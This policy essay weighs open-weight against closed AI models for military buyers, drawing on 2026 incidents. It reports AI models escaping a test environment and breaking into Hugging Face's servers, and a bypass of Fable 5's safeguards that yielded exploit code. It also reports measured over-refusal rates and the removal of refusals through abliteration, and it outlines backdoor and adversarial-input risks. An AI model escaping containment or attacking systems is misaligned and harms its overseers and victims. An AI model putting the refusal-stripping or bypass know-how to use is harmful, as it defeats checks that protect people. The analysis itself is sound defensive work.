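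Two days after the letter, an Nvidia-led group launched the Open Secure AI Alliance. More than 40 technology companies joined to develop open-source tools for cyber defense and to resist calls for restricting open models, according to *Nvidia leads new Open Secure AI Alliance to build shared cybersecurity defenses* (Chen, 2026). Microsoft, IBM and Dell are members, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not join, according to *NVIDIA Rallies Major Tech Giants For Open Secure AI Alliance* (Sweezy, 2026). The alliance's plans are not yet evidence that open models help defenders more than attackers.

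*The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026) recounts how OpenAI models escaped a test environment that July and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face's security team wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, but the safeguards on commercial hosted models blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and malicious code. The team instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and finished in hours a job that would usually take days.

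The incident shows that safeguards can obstruct legitimate work and that an open-weight model can be good enough to do it. Running the model privately also let the team analyze sensitive records without sending them to a vendor. But the incident doesn't show that publishing weights is the only remedy. Ondrejka asks mainly for verified access, so that approved defenders can use the best American models without the usual refusals. This is technically possible, since the US models in the K3 test ran with their safeguards off. Ondrejka acknowledges that an intruder can get around verification by stealing a defender's credentials. Ondrejka is chief technology officer of Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to military commands, and declares a commercial interest in the access rules the article proposes.

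It is still disputed whether defenders gain more than attackers. Zhang doubts that they do, because an attacker needs only one successful exploit while a defender has to guard against all of them. Defenders also hesitate to put unreliable AI tools into the systems that most need protection. Zhang cites an early poll in which experts leaned toward the view that attackers have the advantage, at least in the short term.

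AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best hosted models in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It treats this delay as time for defenders with access to the best hosted models to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities circulate without safeguards. This is some reason to postpone a release, even if open weights eventually help defenders. But the delay only benefits defenders who can get useful help from hosted models, and Hugging Face's team could not.

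Low prices help both defenders and attackers. One full attempt to attack the simulated company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. V4-Pro was weaker at attacking, but a small organization could afford to run it against its own network every day, and a criminal could afford to run it as often against many networks.

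The letter's signatories also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms." This is workable for a hosted model, whose operator can act once someone demonstrates a harm, but if the weights have been published, the demonstration may come too late to protect anyone from the copies already in circulation.

### Marginal risk when the baseline keeps rising

The remaining reply is that a new release matters only for what it adds to the models attackers can already download. If one of those is nearly as good, withholding the new one protects hardly anybody. Gomes also argues that restrictions can make matters worse by pushing people toward foreign providers and unmonitored systems. Most of Gomes's evidence comes from related problems, such as smuggled AI chips and employees using forbidden chatbots, but Hugging Face's team did turn to a Chinese model when American services blocked its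 work.

The reasoning is sound for a single decision if people agree on the baseline. K3 scores eight percentage points higher than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. It adds no new ability compared with the best hosted models, but it makes a weaker version of their abilities available without an operator watching. Zhang notes that shared baselines are often difficult to establish. It is also hard to observe what attackers can already get. Hugging Face, for example, could not tell at first whether its intruder was running on a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or on an unrestricted open-weight model.

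Zhang recounts that when OpenAI assessed gpt-oss-120b before its release in 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best hosted model on practical questions about biological risks. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's open-weight models were already available and performed comparably. Each developer could therefore point to the other two and conclude that its own release made little difference.

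The trouble comes when developers reason this way repeatedly. Let Cₙ be the most dangerous capability that people can use without safeguards after the nth release. The marginal risk of that release depends on the increase,

Cₙ − Cₙ₋₁

and the next developer then starts from Cₙ. If the rule permits any increase up to some limit ε, a series of N releases can raise the total by as much as N × ε without anyone breaking the rule. Using ExploitBench scores as a rough stand-in, three more steps the size of K3's would take open-weight models from 32 to 56 percent, and no single release would have added more than eight points.

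Premise 3 makes this worse. Published copies keep the baseline from falling again, as it could if it consisted only of hosted models that operators can repair or withdraw. A developer who underestimates one model's danger therefore also makes the next release look safer than it is.

A fixed limit avoids the problem. Tse and colleagues define "red lines", outcomes that are unacceptable whatever other developers have already released. But a fixed limit used alone could block a model that adds no risk, since an equally dangerous one is already widely available. A developer can compare the new model both with what is available today and with what was available on a fixed earlier date. For K3, the first comparison gives the eight-point lead over GLM-5.2, which had been out for only a month. The second would also count the gains from GLM-5.2 and earlier models since that date.

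## What the argument means for a defense buyer

Whoever decides whether to release a model has to weigh its marginal risk. By the time a ministry or armed service is choosing a model, the weights are usually already public, and declining to buy won't stop others from using them. The buyer can decide which model runs on its own networks, who can change it, and whether it will still be available next year.

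### The copy on the closed network

Suppose an army downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on its own manuals and installs it on a network with no internet connection. Changes that other people make to their own copies don't affect the army's copy. Someone could change that copy only by tampering with the file before it arrives or gaining access to it afterward.

The army can catch a swapped file by computing its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one number in the file changes, and comparing it with the one the developer published. A match proves only that the army has the file the developer released. If someone planted a backdoor before the release, the hashes will still match, and testing may miss the backdoor because the tester doesn't know what triggers it.

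A more ordinary danger is an insider with permission to load files onto the server, who could use an add-on to strip the safeguards from the army's model. Such an add-on is quick to make and small enough to carry in. The army could stop most of this by checking the hash every time the model loads and restricting who can install add-ons. An insider who can only read files could still steal the fine-tuned weights, along with any information they contain from the army's documents.

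An adversary can also prepare an attack without access to the network. With the base weights, it can calculate how each change to an input shifts the output and test millions of variants unobserved. Even a closed network takes in intercepted messages and captured files, and one of them could contain a passage that makes the model leave something out of a summary. The army's fine-tuning will make some of these attacks fail, but the adversary can prepare many and needs only one to work. When a developer has not published a model's weights, the adversary can rehearse only through a public service, if there is one, and the service's operator may notice.

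This is the only one of the three risks that publication makes worse. The army can reduce it by attacking its own tuned model with the same tools before the adversary does, and by having people review the model's summaries before any decision that depends on them.

### When refusal is the fault

A safeguard can be a defect for a military user when it makes a model refuse a query. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, tried to measure how often this happens. They work at EdgeRunner AI, which sells models to the military. US Army veterans, led by one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 queries without AI help. The queries had to be realistic and common, but also likely to trigger a refusal, so the results are weak evidence of how often a model refuses in a normal working day.

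The team put these queries to 31 public models. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite refused 98.2 percent of them, and DeepSeek R1 answered the most, 66.7 percent. Open weights made no consistent difference, since R1 and gpt-oss-120b are both open-weight models and gpt-oss-120b answered only 2.9 percent. The team counted blank responses separately because these probably came from filters outside the model, which a vendor could remove for a military customer fairly easily. Blank responses made up 12.8 percent of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's results. The scoring software counted a response as an answer unless it contained a phrase typical of refusals and a second model confirmed the refusal, so a response counted as an answer could still be wrong.

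The team then abliterated its own EdgeRunner 20B, a version of gpt-oss-20b fine-tuned for military work. That fine-tuning had left the refusals almost untouched, at 96.7 percent against the original's 97.0. Software searched through 10,000 combinations of edit settings, and the team tested two dozen of the resulting models on the 221 queries and on ordinary military and general tasks. Four of them show the pattern:

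| Version | Queries answered, of 221 | Average change on military tasks | Average change on general tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7 (3.0%) | – | – |
| Light edit | 154 (69.5%) | −2.0% | −2.3% |
| Stronger edit | 195 (88.2%) | −7.1% | −3.8% |
| Strong edit | 206 (93.1%) | −14.3% | −5.6% |
| Heaviest edit | 183 (82.7%) | −34.2% | −10.3% |

The losses are relative, so a model that scored 80 before the edit would score about 78 after the light edit and 69 after the strong one. The light edit makes the model answer 147 more queries and lowers its performance by 2 percent. The strong edit adds another 52 answers but lowers performance by a further 12.3 percentage points, about 17 times as much per extra answer. Still stronger edits damage the model so badly that it answers fewer queries.

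Which version is best depends on how much of the work looks like those 221 queries. Let s be that share, a the answer rate on such queries, and q the accuracy that remains after the edit. If the model answers everything else, the share of useful answers, relative to an unedited model that never refuses, is

q × (1 − s + s·a)

The light edit beats the unedited model once s passes about 3 percent, and the stronger edit overtakes the light one at about 27 percent. The strong edit is never the best choice, even if every query is of this kind. This comparison favors the edited models because it treats a refusal and a wrong answer as equally bad, though a soldier can see a refusal and may not notice a wrong answer. FitzGerald and colleagues examined the heavily edited models' errors and found that the reasoning was as long as before but mistaken more often.

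The losses also varied more by subject than the averages show. The strong edit lowered scores by 28 percent on personnel questions and 24 percent on questions about the C-130 transport aircraft, but only 4 percent on cyber. Even the light edit lowered scores by 13 percent on a general test of common misconceptions. A medical unit and an air wing could reasonably choose different versions, or one of them could reasonably choose none.

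FitzGerald and colleagues call abliteration a stopgap and recommend models trained for military use from an early stage and never taught to refuse legitimate military requests. Their employer would like to sell such models. They may be right, but they did not test one. The company's other entry, a fine-tuned version of Mistral Small 3.2, answered 63.7 percent, slightly less than an unmodified DeepSeek R1. They sensibly distinguish refusals that obstruct a mission from safety behavior that a military model should keep. Abliteration separates the two poorly, so an army that uses it needs other means of stopping unlawful requests.

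Removable safeguards are still an advantage for a defense buyer. With the weights, the buyer can fix excessive refusals itself and measure the side effects, instead of having to persuade the vendor to fix them.

### Six steps to repair a fielded model

Now suppose researchers publish a short phrase that makes the army's base model ignore its instructions.

If a certain phrase triggers a flaw in an open-weight model, an army using the model first has to find out about it. A developer that publishes weights for anyone to download has no list of users to warn, so the army or a contractor has to watch for reports of flaws. The army then needs a fix. The developer may publish corrected weights, or it may have moved on to a successor and lost interest in the old model. Until a fix exists, the army can filter the phrase out of incoming text, which is quick but catches only the versions somebody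 thought of.

The army will often have to repeat its own fine-tuning on the corrected weights, which it can do only if it kept the training examples and still has people who know how to use them. It then has to test whether the flaw is fixed, whether the model still performs its mission tasks, and whether what it refuses has changed.

New weights are in effect a new model, so whoever approved the old version has to decide whether that approval still holds. If the review takes as long as the first one, the army will be running a model with a published fault while it waits.

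Finally, somebody has to replace the old copies. This is easy on a server, but a laptop in a vehicle or a computer on a submarine may not connect to a network for weeks. The files run to many gigabytes, so someone may have to bring them on a drive. The army also needs a record of which device holds which version. Unlike the original developer, it can order its units to delete the old file, so it can recall the model from its own devices even though nobody can recall the copies held elsewhere.

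A closed model on an ordinary commercial service spares the customer most of this work, but the same model installed on a classified network may not. In April 2026, Anthropic told a US appeals court that it could not manipulate its model Claude once the Pentagon had deployed it on classified networks, Newsday reported. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company also said that it had no visibility into the deployed model and no "kill switch", and that the Pentagon could test models before deployment. Anthropic was trying to show that it posed no threat to its customer, but if it has no way to disable the model remotely, it also cannot repair it that way.

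The vendor can still warn the buyer, and it can redo the fine-tuning if it did the original. A contract can also oblige it to supply a fix. The military must still test the new version, approve it and install it on every machine. So a closed model in this setting relieves the buyer of perhaps two or three of the six steps, but the buyer can't make the repair itself if the vendor is slow or the relationship ends.

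Replacing a model takes longer. ASIS International, citing Defense One, reported in early 2026 that removing Claude from Pentagon systems would probably take at least three months. Operators would have to reconfigure the data they feed into models, rethink how they share it with intelligence agencies, and check that the substitutes worked as expected. Replacing an open-weight model would involve much the same work.

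### The June 2026 shutdown

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model: Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for the public, and Mythos 5, with fewer, for selected organizations to use in cyber defense. Three days later the US government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it disabled both models for everyone.

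The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic says every model it tested could produce the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. The company objected that a narrow bypass was not a good reason to recall a model with hundreds of millions of users. It still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

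Mythos 5 came back first, on June 26, for what the Commerce Department called "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic promised in exchange to look for security problems and fix them, report malicious use to the government, and contribute to standards for later models.

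The shutdown worked extremely well as a recall. If the bypass had been as dangerous as the government feared, the shutdown would have blocked it worldwide, and no developer of an open-weight model could have done the same.

The same events are alarming for a defense ministry outside the United States, because its staff were the people the order named. If they had been using Fable 5 for planning or software maintenance, they would have lost it that evening and waited almost three weeks to get it back, because of a weakness that other models apparently shared. Moving to another American company might not have helped much. Wingrove and Metz report that OpenAI, at the administration's request, limited its new GPT-5.6 to partners the US government had approved.

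An export order against an open-weight model could stop the developer from offering more downloads, and perhaps from helping foreign users with repairs, but the ministry's existing copy would keep running. The supplier's inability to recall a faulty model also protects the buyer from losing a working one. A buyer could have that protection and still be able to recall the model only if it held every copy itself.

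Where a model runs matters as much as whether its weights are public. The shutdown worked because Anthropic controlled the service. If Anthropic's account of classified deployments is accurate, a closed model on an isolated military network would keep working until the military switched it off, much as an open-weight model would.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon had already disagreed with the same supplier, Anthropic, over how its model could be used. In February 2026, the Pentagon was pressing four AI companies to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Anthropic would not permit mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. An administration official complained that these boundaries were unclear and that Claude might unexpectedly block some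 uses.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then had the department designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the department formally notified Anthropic in early March, canceled its contracts and began removing Claude. In court, Anthropic pointed out that the department was also requiring it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, so a buyer may still need a model for some time after deciding to drop it.

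Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the department may choose its contractors but calls the designation an abuse of a law meant to stop sabotage. A judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation in August, but in September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the one challenged in the brief. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

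That phrase combines two risks that a buyer should consider separately. A vendor may withdraw a model, which running it on an isolated network protects against. A model may also refuse in the middle of a task because of its training, and that tendency remains wherever the weights are run. Anthropic's statement that it has no kill switch addresses only withdrawal. Buyers need to test for refusals, as FitzGerald and colleagues did, in open-weight models as much as in closed ones. Neither isolation nor testing settles the original dispute over what a contract should allow.

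In May, the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put AI on classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and Reflection AI. Nvidia publishes open-weight models, and Reflection turned to building them in 2025. The department said it wanted to prevent "AI vendor lock", according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon makes agreements with 7 companies to add AI to classified networks*. The timing suggests that the dispute had made the department more aware of the risk of lock-in, though any large customer has reason enough to want several suppliers. Most of the seven are best known for closed models or cloud services, so the agreements are better evidence that the department wants a range of suppliers than that it prefers open weights.

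### The industrial case for open models

*Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a 2024 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), treats models as something the military has to buy and maintain for years. It argues that open models could attract more suppliers, let several companies compete to maintain them, run on the military's own machines, and serve specialized uses that large vendors neglect.

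The maintenance argument is the strongest. The US Army has learned to demand the technical data for its aircraft, because without it only the manufacturer can service them. In its nearly $70 billion program for a new assault aircraft, it turned down a bid that was $3.6 billion cheaper, partly because the bidder's plans for open access were incomplete. CSIS compares model weights to that data, because a contractor that has them can retune the model as conditions change instead of going through the original vendor.

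The comparison is good but overstates what the weights provide. An aircraft manual tells a mechanic what each part does, whereas people can retrain a model's weights without understanding them. Buying a product built on open weights also does not guarantee access to the finished version. EdgeRunner 20B started from OpenAI's public weights, but FitzGerald and colleagues say finished military models should stay closed for national security reasons. If the contractor keeps the tuned weights and the training examples, the army can go back to the public model but not to the one its soldiers use.

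The argument about suppliers has held up less well. CSIS noted that well-resourced organizations had made many of the competitive open models, and asked whether Chinese models would take over if American ones disappeared. By 2026, the strongest open-weight models were Chinese, and many Western ministries will not accept them. A ministry may therefore have few suppliers it can use. CSIS called its evidence preliminary and asked for a proper estimate of costs.

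### Questions for any supplier

A buyer can put the same questions to a company selling a closed model and to a contractor offering an adapted open one:

- Who can change, restrict or disable the model once it is installed? The supplier should demonstrate the answer with the network disconnected, including after any license key expires.
- If the contract ends, or a government orders the supplier to stop, can we keep using this version, and for how long?
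- Which of our own queries does it refuse? If we remove those refusals, or you do, what happens to its accuracy on the rest of our work?
- Do we receive the fine-tuned weights, the training examples and the tests, so that another company could take over?
- Where did the base model come from, who has altered it since, and how can we verify the file at each stage?
- Has anyone attacked this version with full access to its base weights? For an open-weight base, the buyer should assume that an adversary already has.
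- Who will tell us about a new flaw, and how long will you keep repairing this version after its successor comes out?
- How long did your last repair take, from the first report to the last disconnected device? A supplier that has never done one should rehearse it before the buyer signs.
- Which other model have we tested for the same job, and how quickly could we switch?

The supplier can't answer the last one. If the ministry can't either, its bargaining position is weak whichever kind of model it buys.
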